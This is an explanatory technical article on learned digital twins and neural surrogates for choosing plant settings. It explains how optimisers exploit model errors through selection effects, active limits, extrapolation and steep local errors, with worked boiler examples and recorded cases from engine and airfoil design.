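# Learned digital twins as surrogates for physical systems: choosing plant settings with a neural model, and how the choice can be unsafe

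## What a learned digital twin is and how it is used to choose settings

A learned digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as a boiler, an engine or a building's cooling system. Engineers fit it to data instead of deriving it from the laws of physics alone. It predicts how the system will respond to given settings. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second, so an optimisation program can try a very large number of settings on the model and pick those with the lowest predicted fuel use or emissions. Whether those settings are cheap and safe on the real system depends on how closely the model matches the system at those settings.

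Process engineers call the physical system the plant, which can be an engine or a wing as well as a factory. A configuration is one complete choice of the settings or design parameters that the search may vary. The cost is the quantity to minimise, such as fuel use or drag. A limit is a bound that the plant must stay within for safety, such as a maximum metal temperature.

A surrogate is a fast model that stands in for the plant or for a slow simulation of it. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) gives two reasons for using one. Sometimes nobody has a formula that connects the settings to the outcome, but records of past operation exist. In other cases engineers have a formula that an optimisation program cannot easily handle, so they run it many times in advance and train a network on the results. Surrogates are older than neural networks,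 and the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) lists several types: statistical fits to data, reduced-order models that keep some structure from the governing equations, and simplified models such as a simulation on a coarser grid. An ordinary neural network is a statistical fit whose structure does not reflect the physics, so its accuracy depends on the data it was trained on.

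### Digital models, digital shadows and digital twins

The term "digital twin" came from NASA planning work around 2010, where it meant a simulation that mirrors the life of a single vehicle. *The Role of Surrogate Models in the Development of Digital Twins* (Chakraborty, Adhikari and Ganguli, 2020) describes an early proposal by Tuegel and co-workers to give every aircraft in a fleet its own twin, identified by tail number, because no two aircraft have the same combination of loads, missions and pilots. By that standard, a network trained on records from fifty boilers of one make is a surrogate for the make, and it becomes the twin of a single boiler once measurements from that boiler are used to correct it.

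Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sort digital copies by how data travel between the copy and the plant. With a digital model, people transfer the data by hand in both directions. With a digital shadow, measurements reach the copy automatically, but a person has to make any change to the plant. With a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways. In the manufacturing literature, they found little work on full twins and more on models and shadows. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, cite a later review by Kreuzer and colleagues in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the model to the physical system.

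The National Academies' definition requires that data from the physical counterpart keep updating the model, that the model can predict, and that its predictions inform decisions, but a person may carry those decisions back to the plant. If a boiler's operators read a recommended air flow off a screen and set it themselves, the system is a shadow under Kritzinger and colleagues' scheme but would count as a twin under the National Academies' definition. The difference matters somewhat in practice because an automatic return path removes the person who might have noticed an odd setting. People also commonly use "twin" for a network that was trained once on last year's records and never updated, though it is one only in a loose sense.

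### The kinds of network

The plainest kind, and the one Fang and Serra recommend for optimisation, is the feedforward network with rectified linear units, or ReLU network. The settings enter at one end and pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights w, adds a constant b, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

h = max{0, w·x + b}

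Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs match the recorded outcomes.

Fang and Serra illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and five neurons. One neuron computes max{0, x₂ − 0.7}, which is zero until x₂ exceeds 0.7 and then rises in step with x₂. This neuron has a negative weight in the final sum, so its rising value lowers the prediction. Each neuron switches on along its own straight line, and the five lines divide the square of possible inputs into 12 pieces. Within each piece the prediction is a plane, so the whole surface looks like folded paper.

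Engineers also use several relatives of this network:

- An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, with different random starts or different samples of the data. Their average serves as the prediction, and their disagreement as a rough sign of uncertainty.
- A neural operator maps a whole function to another function, for instance the temperature along a boundary to the temperature field inside. After training it can handle a family of such problems instead of one.
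- A physics-informed network has a training objective with two parts, one for mismatch with the data and one for violation of known physical equations. The equations act as a penalty, so the finished network satisfies them only approximately.
- A grey-box model joins physical equations to a learned part, such as a heat balance with a network for the one term that nobody can calculate. The National Academies call this hybrid modelling.

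In theory, a large enough ReLU network can match most functions to within any chosen error ε at every valid input. But training may not find such a network, and engineers often use networks smaller than the theory requires.

### The optimisation problem

Let x be a configuration, f(x) the plant's response to it, and f̂(x) the network's prediction of that response. The problem an engineer would like to solve is

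minimise cost(x, f(x)) subject to f(x) ≤ limit.

Evaluating f means running the plant, so the program solves a different problem, in which f̂ replaces f:

minimise cost(x, f̂(x)) subject to f̂(x) ≤ limit.

Load, weather and fuel quality also affect the response, so the network takes them as inputs, but the search holds them fixed. In the continuous version that Chen and colleagues describe, the program reads the plant's current state, solves the optimization problem, applies the resulting settings, and repeats when new measurements arrive.

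Training and searching use the same network in opposite ways, as Fang and Serra point out. During training the inputs are fixed and the weights change; during the search the weights are fixed and the inputs change. For a ReLU network the search can be exact, because linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable z reproduce each neuron. Write g for the neuron's weighted sum w·x + b, and split it into a positive part h and a negative part h̄:

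g = h − h̄, 0 ≤ h ≤ H·z, 0 ≤ h̄ ≤ H̄·(1 − z), z = 0 or 1.

If z = 1, the last constraint forces h̄ to zero, so h = g and the neuron is on. If z = 0, h is zero and the neuron is off. The constants H and H̄ must be large enough never to cut off a value that g can take, but very large ones cause numerical trouble. Combining these constraints for every neuron gives a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that mature software can solve. Solving it can become slow as networks grow, so many practitioners use faster methods that return a local optimum, a configuration better than its neighbours but perhaps not the best overall.

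An unsafe configuration is one that meets the limit in the model and breaks it on the plant:

f̂(x) ≤ limit, but f(x) > limit.

The network can also make the opposite mistake and predict a violation that would not happen. The search then passes over a good setting without anyone noticing, which wastes money but is not dangerous.

### An invented boiler

An invented boiler, with invented numbers, illustrates these definitions. Its two settings are the air supply, x₁, and the tilt of the burners, x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost is fuel per unit of output. The limit is that the metal of the steam tubes must stay at or below 580 °C. A network predicts the fuel use and the metal temperature.

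The network's builders tested it on data they had kept out of training. The held-out error is the difference between the network's predictions and the actual outcomes in that data. For the boiler's temperature, this error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The predictions are therefore neither too high nor too low on average, and if the errors are normally distributed, about two thirds of them are within 3 °C of the true value.

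Suppose the search returns x = (0.35, 0.80) with a predicted temperature of 579 °C, which meets the 580 °C limit. If the error at that point were a random draw from the same normal curve, the metal would still have about a 37% chance of exceeding the limit. Engineers therefore keep a margin, a distance between the predicted value and the limit. Requiring a prediction of 574 °C or lower would leave a margin of at least two standard deviations and reduce that chance to at most about 2.3%.

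Both percentages apply only if the search picks its configuration independently of the network's error. But a search for low cost tends to settle where that error makes the cost look lower than it is, a behaviour called exploitation.

### The parts of the plant-model gap

The plant-model gap is the difference between what the plant does and what the surrogate predicts at the same configuration, f(x) − f̂(x). For a temperature limit, a positive gap is the dangerous direction. When a network has learned from a simulator s, the gap is a sum of three differences:

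f_now(x) − f̂(x) = [f_now(x) − f_then(x)] + [f_then(x) − s(x)] + [s(x) − f̂(x)]

Here f_then is the plant as it was when engineers matched the simulator to it, and f_now is the plant today. From right to left, the brackets contain the network's error in copying the simulator, the simulator's error in copying the plant, and the change in the plant since engineers matched the simulator to it.

Suppose the boiler's network learned from simulator runs and predicts 575 °C at some configuration where the simulator would give 578 °C. When the boiler was new, its tubes ran at 582 °C because of an uneven flow of hot gas that the simulator leaves out. Ash has since built up on the furnace walls, which now absorb less heat, so hotter gas reaches the tubes and the metal is at 587 °C. The prediction is now 12 °C too low, and only 3 °C of that is the network's error in reproducing the simulator. If the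 held-out data also came from the simulator, they could reveal only that 3 °C error, however many points the builders tested.

More simulator runs shrink only the network's share of the gap. The National Academies warn that a computational model may contain errors of form that no amount of data can resolve. Change over time poses another problem because a short comparison can miss it. Chakraborty and colleagues study a simple vibrating system whose stiffness and mass drift over its service life. They put the drift on a separate "slow time", counted for example in flight cycles, because the system looks constant within any one vibration. Similarly, a boiler that fouls over months would pass a comparison made in one afternoon but could fail the same comparison months later.

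Training on plant records removes the need for a simulator, and held-out error then measures the network against the plant itself, apart from faults in the sensors. However, as Chen and colleagues note, data from a plant under normal control may fill only a narrow part of the possible settings and represent conditions near the constraints poorly. A cost-saving search often ends up in those conditions, where the network may have to extrapolate beyond its data. *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO$_2$ Reduction Potential* (2025) describes this problem at a gas-fired power plant. The networks did reasonably well on test data, with an R² of at least 0.85 (1 would be perfect), yet the first optimum for an output of 950 MW lay well outside the range in which two linked measurements of one turbine normally move. A validity domain, the set of configurations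 at which engineers allow the surrogate to be used, is meant to exclude such answers.

### Designing a part, recommending set-points, training a controller

In design work, the configuration is a shape or a set of dimensions, and the search takes place before the part exists. Because there is no plant to measure, the network has usually learned from a simulator, and it is not a digital twin in the strict sense. The designer has time to test the chosen shape with a slow, independent simulation or a prototype before anyone depends on it.

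Set-points are target values for a plant in operation, and the search for them is repeated as conditions change. *Data-driven Bi-level Optimization of Thermal Power Systems with embedded Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks trained on operating records from a 660 MW coal plant and a 395 MW gas turbine system. The optimiser searches for settings that give high power output at a low turbine heat rate, which is the heat used per unit of electricity. It stops at a local optimum because finding one takes only seconds, which is fast enough to keep up with the process. Each new search could recommend an unsafe configuration, though an operator can still refuse it.

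When the aim is to train a controller, the search varies a policy, a rule that turns the plant's current state into an action, and uses the network to simulate the plant during training. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes a system of this kind that learned to control combustion by offline reinforcement learning, which uses existing data instead of experiments on a live boiler. Its developers installed it in four large coal-fired plants in China and reported a maximum increase in combustion efficiency of 0.56%. Operators there consulted it for reference and adjusted the combustion themselves. Without an operator making the adjustments, a controller may act many times an hour on states that nobody has reviewed.

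Model predictive control falls between set-point search and a trained policy. The program uses the model to plan a sequence of future actions, applies only the first, takes new measurements and plans again. Both this method and policy training often feed the network's predictions back into it as inputs for the next time step, so small errors can accumulate.

### Verification and validation

Verifying a network means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a given set. For the boiler, the property might be that the predicted temperature stays at or below 574 °C for every configuration with x₁ below 0.6. Testing a million configurations would not prove this, because there would still be untested ones between them. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) observes that verification can be reduced to an optimisation problem of the same type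 as the search. The problem is to maximise the predicted temperature over the region, and the property holds if the global maximum is no higher than 574 °C. Finding a local maximum is not enough, because the predicted temperature could be higher elsewhere in the region.

Validation means checking predictions against the plant or an independent simulation. It provides evidence about the real plant, but only at the points checked. A network can pass verification and still be wrong about the tube temperature by 12 °C, because the proof is about f̂, while f determines the actual temperature. Readers from simulation engineering may know "verification" in a different sense. The National Academies use it for checking whether a program correctly solves the equations of its mathematical model, rather than proving a property of a trained network. Their "validation", the degree to which a model represents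 the real world for its intended use, is close to the sense used here.

### The order of the work

Engineers first decide which settings the data must cover and collect the data from the plant, a simulator or both. They then train the network, measure its held-out error, and set up the search with limits, a margin and a validity domain. Before anyone applies the configurations that the search returns, engineers check them. The checks include a selection-aware audit, which compares predictions with reality at the configurations the search picked instead of at random ones, and, where feasible, a proof about the network. Settings that pass go to a trial on the plant, in small steps and with a way to revert them. If the trial succeeds and the system enters regular use, engineers monitor it, because the boiler continues to foul after testing ends.

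## Why the search finds the model's errors

A held-out error of 3 °C is the model's typical error on configurations drawn at random. The search returns one configuration, chosen for its good predictions. The error there can be several times larger because the search picks the best of many imperfect predictions, tends to stop right at a limit, can leave the range of the data, and can follow steep local errors inside that range.

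### Picking the best of many predictions

Suppose three boiler configurations use the same amount of fuel, and a network predicts the fuel use of each with an independent random error. The configuration with the lowest prediction will look best only because of its error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value. It showed that the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favors projects whose value was overestimated.

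The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that alternative should expect its true value to fall 0.85 below the estimate. This shortfall is smaller when the true values differ, though the original article overstated the reduction. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives a shortfall of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. At three standard deviations apart, the best alternative is chosen 98% of the time.

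The effect grows with the number of candidates. The table gives the expected size of the most favourable error among N independent normal errors, and the corresponding temperature error for the invented boiler, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 °C.

| Candidates | Most favourable error, in standard deviations | For the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 °C |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 °C |
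| 10,000 | 3.85 | 11.6 °C |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 14.6 °C |

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove three theorems about why a search finds a model's errors. They assume the search maximises a value, so the harmful error is over-prediction. For quantities that should be kept low, such as fuel cost or metal temperature, the harmful error is under-prediction, and the same mathematics applies with the signs reversed.

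Their Theorem 1 states that a high R² is compatible with the worst possible choice. The proof is a simple construction. Half of N candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate is exactly right about all of them except one worthless candidate, for which it predicts 1 + β, slightly more than 1. The search picks that candidate, and

R² = 1 − 4(1 + β)²/N.

With 10,000 candidates and β = 0.1, the surrogate's R² is 0.9995, but the candidate the search picks is worth nothing. The theorem also covers the opposite case, where a surrogate with a poor R² still leads to the right choice. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, R² is −161, but the search picks the candidate worth 1.

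The same point holds for mean squared error (Theorem 2). Suppose there are 100 candidates, one worth 10 and the rest worth 0. Surrogate A is wrong by 2 everywhere, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It predicts at least 8 for the good candidate and at most 2 for any other, so the search chooses correctly. Surrogate B is perfect except at one worthless candidate, where it predicts 20, so the search picks that one. Both surrogates have a mean squared error of 4. The loss from a choice is at most the under-prediction of the truly best candidate plus the over-prediction of the chosen one. Mean squared error gives these two errors almost no weight because it averages over all candidates.

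These two theorems show what can happen, using errors placed by hand. Theorem 3 concerns random errors. It assumes that the error at each candidate has a mean of zero and is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The expected over-prediction at the chosen candidate is then at most

2σ √(ln N),

whether or not the errors at different candidates depend on one another. For a matching lower bound, Ma and Zhao take candidates that are all equally good, with independent normal errors. There the expected over-prediction is at least (1 − 1/e)·σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and this also grows at least as fast as √(ln N). For the boiler and 10,000 candidates the two bounds are 18.2 °C and 7.1 °C, on either side of the 11.6 °C in the table.

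Because the square root of a logarithm grows slowly, searching a million candidates instead of 10,000 adds only 3 °C. But Theorem 3 assumes that the error at each candidate would average zero if the network were retrained many times. This is a stronger condition than a mean error of zero on held-out data, which is an average across configurations. A network can have a held-out mean of zero while predicting 12 °C too low in one corner of the settings and slightly too high elsewhere. The theorem does not bound the loss from a search in such a corner.

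### Stopping at the limit

*Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) notes that the best answer to a constrained problem usually lies on the boundary of what the limits allow. Suppose that, within the range of the boiler data, less air saves fuel but makes the tubes hotter. The search then reduces the air until the predicted temperature reaches the 580 °C limit, which engineers call an active limit. If the temperature error is symmetric around zero, the metal is above 580 °C about half the time. A more accurate network would not change that fraction, because half of a narrower error distribution still lies above its centre. With a 6 °C margin, the search stops at a predicted 574 °C, and the metal exceeds the limit about 2.3% of the time, not counting any effect of selection.

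Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, found the same pattern when designing a pair of telecommunication satellites. They maximised one satellite's working life under limits on propellant, launch mass and the time taken to reach orbit. The optimum lay exactly on two of these limits. When they varied uncertain quantities such as thruster efficiency, the design violated each of those two limits in about 50% of cases and the others in almost none. Tightening the two limits by one standard deviation cut the violation rate to 16–18%, two standard deviations cut it to under 2%, and three to 0.01% or less. The three-deviation margin reduced the satellite's life from 20.4 to 19.4 years. The uncertainty was in physical quantities rather than a learned model, but in both cases a small error can take the design past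 a limit it already sits on.

These percentages treat the error at the chosen point as an ordinary random draw, but selection makes an unsafe choice more likely. Suppose 10,000 unsafe candidate configurations all have a true temperature of 585 °C. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the network predicts 580 °C or lower for about 478 of them. Requiring a prediction of 574 °C or lower excludes nearly all of these, because the network would have to underestimate the temperature by at least 11 °C, which has a probability of about 0.00012. Even so, about 1.2 unsafe configurations pass on average, and if the errors are independent there is a 71% chance that at least one does. If even one passes, the search will tend to choose it over a configuration that really is at 574 °C, because hotter configurations save fuel.

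Whether the chosen settings are safe also depends on how the cost varies with each setting. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a two-setting example. The true limit is u + v ≤ 1, with both settings between 0 and 1, but the surrogate omits u and checks only v ≤ 1, so its error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points and limits v to at most 0.1. If the cost falls as v rises and u falls, the search chooses u = 0, v = 0.1, which is safe. If the cost falls as both rise, it chooses u = 1, v = 0.1, where the true sum is 1.1. Raising the margin to 0.99 still leaves a sum of 1.01. If 30% of the problems have the second kind of cost, 30% of the answers break the limit, for any margin that covers less than 100% of random points.

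The same authors tested learned limits on simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. With no safety margin, the settings the search returned broke the true limit in 49%, 37% and 51% of problems. These rates are not far from the 50% expected if the best settings lie right at the learned limit and the model is equally likely to err in either direction. Adding a margin large enough to cover the model's error on roughly 90% of random inputs hardly helped, with rates of 49%, 35% and 49%.

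Thind and colleagues tested whether the margin failed simply because settings near a limit are harder to predict. On the reactor and the chemical plant, they compared the settings the optimiser returned with random points equally close to the limit. In almost every run, the margin covered the returned settings less often than the random points, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In the worst run, it covered only 17% of the returned settings. Most of the failures must therefore come from the optimiser's choice of settings rather than from their closeness to the limit. Some of the surrogates were symbolic formulas, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

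### Leaving the range of the data

A ReLU network's prediction is made up of finitely many flat pieces, and the outermost ones extend without limit. Far enough from the data, moving further in the same direction switches no more neurons on or off, so the prediction continues in a straight line. In Fang and Serra's small network, the neuron that switches on at x₂ = 0.7 keeps lowering the prediction as x₂ rises.

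Because a ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, its predictions eventually follow a straight line in any direction, but that line might begin only far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that it begins close to the data. The paper proves that the slope of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range had an R² above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

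A calculation shows what this does to a search. Let the boiler's true fuel use, on some convenient scale, be

100 + 500(x₁ − 0.2)²,

where x₁ is the air supply. Fuel use is lowest at x₁ = 0.2, and with less air than that some fuel leaves the furnace unburnt. The plant's records cover only x₁ from 0.3 to 0.9. At 0.3 fuel use is 105 and is falling by 100 per unit as the air is reduced. A network that fits the records perfectly and continues in a straight line predicts 75 at x₁ = 0, where the truth is 120. The search goes to zero air, or as far in that direction as the other limits let it.

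The sign of this error depends on which way the curve bends. A straight continuation of a curve that bends upwards always lies below the curve. So if fuel use and metal temperature both bend upwards outside the data, the network underestimates both, and the configuration looks economical and safe. Where a curve bends downwards, the network overestimates, and the search avoids those settings. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) describes an engine problem in which this kind of error led the search to an optimum in a region without training data.

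*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks built from tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, tend towards a constant outside their data. That removes the endless downward slope, but a predicted temperature that levels off at 575 °C is no safer if the true temperature keeps rising. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, is close to zero on one side and close to a straight line on the other.

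Extrapolation sometimes works. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network recovers a linear function everywhere if the training data are plentiful enough and extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, the errors outside the training data became much larger. Plant records often contain inputs that barely change, because operators leave some settings alone for years.

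### Following steep errors inside the data

Training makes a network's outputs match the recorded values. It does not directly control the slopes between them, and a gradient search, which repeatedly moves the settings in the direction that lowers the prediction fastest, depends on slopes. Write the prediction as f̂ = f + e, where e is the network's error. Then

slope of f̂ = slope of f + slope of e.

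When the search is far from the best settings, the slope of the plant's true response is usually larger than the slope of the model's error, so the search improves the plant's actual performance. Near the best settings, the true response is nearly flat, so most of the remaining movement follows the slope of the error.

The same effect occurs in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in the direction to which a network is most sensitive, so that the output changes a great deal while the right answer hardly changes. The altered input can be well within the range of the training data. The effect grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a large boiler has 100 adjustable settings, and in some neighbourhood the network's slope along each is wrong by 2 °C per unit, too high for some and too low for others. Moving every setting up or down by 0.05 at random produces 100 errors of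 0.1 °C, which mostly cancel and leave a typical total of 1 °C. If each setting instead moves in the direction that makes its error lower the prediction, the errors add up to 10 °C. Tests at random nearby points would typically find only the 1 °C error.

*RoMA* (2021) treats design problems in which the only information is a fixed set of past results. It warns that plain gradient search on a neural surrogate easily finds adversarial examples, whose predicted score is far from the true one, and it trains the surrogate to be less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) makes gradient search part of the training. It searches the unfinished model from points in the data and trains the model to predict lower values for the configurations the search reaches.

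A local error can also be too small for testing to find. If the boiler's network has a false dip measuring 0.02 by 0.02 on the two settings, the dip covers 0.04% of the square, and a test on 1,000 random points has a 67% chance of missing it. A better optimiser can then make the result on the plant worse. A gradient search falls into the dip only if it starts or passes nearby, but an exact solver, which Fang and Serra's formulation permits, is certain to return a point in the dip if the lowest predicted cost is there.

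### Conditions that weaken the argument

The calculation with 10,000 configurations at 585 °C assumed independent errors, which is unrealistic because a continuous network makes similar errors on neighbouring configurations. Correlation leaves the expected number of unsafe configurations that pass at 1.2, but it can greatly lower the chance that any pass. If the configurations fall into 100 groups and each group shares one error, the chance drops from 71% to 1.2%. If all 10,000 share the same error, the chance is 0.012%, but when that happens, all 10,000 pass. Ma and Zhao note that with correlated errors, a measure of the effective number of candidates replaces ln N in their theorem. This effective number can't be determined from the number of configurations a solver has tried, so the table above is a better guide to how the effect grows than to its size at a particular plant.

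Selection is less of a problem when there are few options. An engineer who compares three designs that differ by several times the model's error loses little to selection, as Smith and Winkler's corrected figures show. Stopping at the limit is a problem only when a limit is active. Thind and colleagues added a penalty to the cost to pull the answer towards a fixed point that meets the true limit with a margin. With the strongest penalty, the margin covered all the returned settings in 28 of 30 runs.

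Smooth problems with few settings are the best case. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) proves that a one-layer ReLU network with a single input generalises well to functions of limited steepness if it fits the data with the smallest possible weights. With two settings, engineers can take measurements across the whole square of configurations. Measuring the boiler at intervals of 0.05 takes 441 points, which puts every configuration within about 0.035 of a measured one. If neither the true temperature nor the predicted one changes by more than 50 °C per unit of distance, the error anywhere is at most 3.5 °C more than the error at the nearest measured point. This bound holds for any configuration the search picks, but the same grid for ten settings would need more than 10 trillion points. Engineers must also establish that the 50 °C limit holds for both the plant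 and the network.

### What more data changes

More data of the same kind reduces the harm from selection but does not remove it, because the expected over-prediction is proportional to σ. Widening a search from 100 to a million candidates nearly doubles the most favourable error, so σ would have to fall by almost half to compensate. If σ falls with the square root of the number of records, as it does in simple statistical problems, that reduction requires almost four times as many records.

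At an active limit without a margin, extra data makes violations smaller but not less frequent. If σ were 0.3 °C instead of 3 °C, the tubes would still exceed 580 °C about half the time, typically by a few tenths of a degree, which would be harmless in many plants. The extra data would still help in practice, because a much smaller margin would then be enough.

When a model extrapolates, where the data lie matters far more than how much there is. Another year of records with x₁ between 0.3 and 0.9 would not correct the false prediction at zero air, but a few measurements below 0.3 would. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) constructs an example in which a surrogate fitted to a larger dataset returned a point that badly violated the true limit, because the data were unevenly spread. A method that fitted small local models and stayed where data supported them met the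 limit almost exactly.

Steep local errors shrink as the data become denser, but sampling densely everywhere is impractical when there are many dimensions. Data from the places where the search goes are more useful. Thind and colleagues retrained the part of one method that sets the size of the margin, adding 2,100 points that the search had returned or that lay near the boundary. At equal cost, violations fell from 33% to 12% on the reactor and from 34% to 23% on the chemical plant, but only from 44% to 43% on the water network. Retraining also changes the surface that the next search explores, which can create false dips elsewhere.

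Adding more records won't correct an error that every record shares. For example, the simulator may leave out a flow of hot gas, or the operators may have a habit that makes one setting appear to cause an effect that another setting causes.

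## Recorded cases of exploited models, and cases where it did not happen

Researchers have recorded exploitation in real trained networks and in constructed examples. They have also recorded searches that ended at sound configurations. Most of these studies concern design problems, where a slower simulator can check the answer.

### An engine with negative emissions

The network in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* predicts a car engine's torque and its nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide emissions each second from the fuel injection rate, engine speed and compression ratio. The training data covered 64 trips of 25 minutes, with one observation per second. The optimiser then planned a new 25-minute trip. It chose a fuel rate and an engine speed for each of the 1,500 seconds and one compression ratio for the whole trip, 3,001 numbers in all, to minimise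 a weighted sum of the two emissions while delivering the required torque.

At first, each input only had to lie between its lowest and highest values in the training data. The search returned a solution with negative predicted emissions, which is physically impossible, so the researchers knew that the prediction was wrong without running a simulation. When they plotted the solution, they saw combinations of fuel rate and engine speed that lay far from any training data. Each value was within its own range, but the recorded combinations cover only a small part of the space those ranges allow. The researchers then confined the search to the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point, and the solutions resembled the recorded trips.

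This error was noticeable because emissions cannot be negative. If the true emissions at the chosen settings had been 10 units and the network had predicted 4, the result would have looked like a very good engine. Forcing the network's output to be zero or higher would have hidden the error without correcting the network. The solutions inside the hull are more believable because they resemble real trips, but that resemblance does not confirm their predicted emissions.

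### One wing-section model in three studies

*NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) presents a neural network that predicts the lift and drag of an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. It stands in for XFoil, a standard program that calculates the flow around an airfoil but sometimes fails to converge, giving no usable answer. Sharpe and Hansman ran XFoil on about 7.9 million random combinations of airfoil shape and flow conditions, and it converged on 56% of them. The network learned lift and drag from the converged cases. The failures helped to train an extra output, analysis confidence, which runs from 0 to 1 and tends to be low where XFoil fails. The largest version of the network had a mean drag error of 2.0% on held-out cases and 0.37% on a set of simple cases.

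To find out whether an optimiser would exploit these errors, Sharpe and Hansman chose a problem with a known answer. An expert had designed the DAE-11 airfoil for the *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft, and later published the design problem in detail. The task is to minimise the average drag at six values of lift. The airfoil must be thick enough in two places to hold the wing's spars, and must stay within a limit on pitching moment, the tendency of the air to twist the wing nose-down. Sharpe and Hansman list no constraint on confidence for this problem. The search took about seven seconds on a laptop. They then analysed the result in XFoil, along with the DAE-11 and an airfoil optimised with XFoil itself, and all three had similar shapes and drag.

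The optimised airfoils had one fault, a slight hollow in the lower surface. On the real aircraft, the thin plastic covering would have lifted away from the wing's ribs there. The airfoil optimised with XFoil had the same hollow, so the network did not cause it. The optimisation problem did not include a requirement to avoid hollows in the lower surface.

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) includes the same *Daedalus* problem among its 103 aerodynamic design tasks, and adds a requirement that confidence stay above 0.90 at all six values of lift. Five optimisers found acceptable airfoils. For the best four, the average drag computed by NeuralFoil and XFoil differed by no more than 0.50%. For the fifth, which was thicker and more strongly curved, it differed by 2.67%. The five designs ranked in the same order under both programs.

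The benchmark's other airfoil task, which asks for the highest ratio of lift to drag at a single angle and flow condition, had a different result. With no constraints, the optimisers found airfoils with predicted ratios of 400 to 700 and confidence close to zero. Fazliani and colleagues call these shapes aerodynamically meaningless. With the constraints, which included confidence above 0.90, four optimisers followed by a local refinement all reached a predicted ratio of about 360. XFoil gave about 327 for the same airfoils, roughly 9% less.

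An airfoil with a true ratio of 327 may still be close to the best available, so the 9% error does not prove that the search chose badly. Errors at a limit are harder to tolerate. NeuralFoil's pitching moment was off by 0.003 to 0.005 at the task's limit, and Fazliani and colleagues tightened that limit from −0.133 to −0.125 during the refinement so that the final airfoils would also pass in XFoil.

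The clearest failure is in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used the neural network NeuralFoil to design a small glider's wing together with its flight path. The method normally requires NeuralFoil's confidence to be at least 0.6 at the conditions the glider meets in flight. Removing this requirement for one task, landing in the shortest distance, lowered the predicted objective (lower is better) from 192 to 160, an apparent improvement of 17%, but confidence fell to nearly zero. The resulting airfoil was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper and lower curves crossed, so nobody could build it. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, and at the remaining points the network's median error was 13%. With the requirement in place, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error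 was 3.5%.

The 13% probably understates the error, because it covers only the points XFoil could solve. For the same reason, we don't know how well the airfoil designed without the requirement actually performs. The gains with the requirement are better supported. When Affinita and colleagues recalculated their final designs using XFoil's values instead of the network's, the average glide on the long-distance task was still 60 m, compared with 24 m for the starting airfoils.

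| Task | Confidence required | Comparison with XFoil at the chosen design |
|---|---|---|
| *Daedalus* airfoil (Sharpe and Hansman) | None listed | Drag similar to that of an airfoil optimised with XFoil |
| *Daedalus* airfoil (Fazliani and colleagues) | Above 0.90 | Within 0.50% for four optimisers, 2.67% at worst |
| Highest lift-to-drag ratio (Fazliani and colleagues) | Above 0.90 | Predicted ratio about 9% too high |
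| Short landing (Affinita and colleagues) | At least 0.6 | Median error 3.5% |
| Short landing (Affinita and colleagues) | None | XFoil failed at 92% of points, median error 13% at the rest |

### Why the outcomes differ

The two airfoil tasks in ShapeBench used the same limits on thickness, pitching moment and confidence, but the error was about 9% in one and at most 0.50% for the best four designs in the other. The second task averaged over six conditions, which explains part of the difference, because an error that makes a design look better at one value of lift may not do so at the others. If the six errors were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the error to 42% of a single one. The error was actually about 18 times smaller, so averaging cannot be the main reason.

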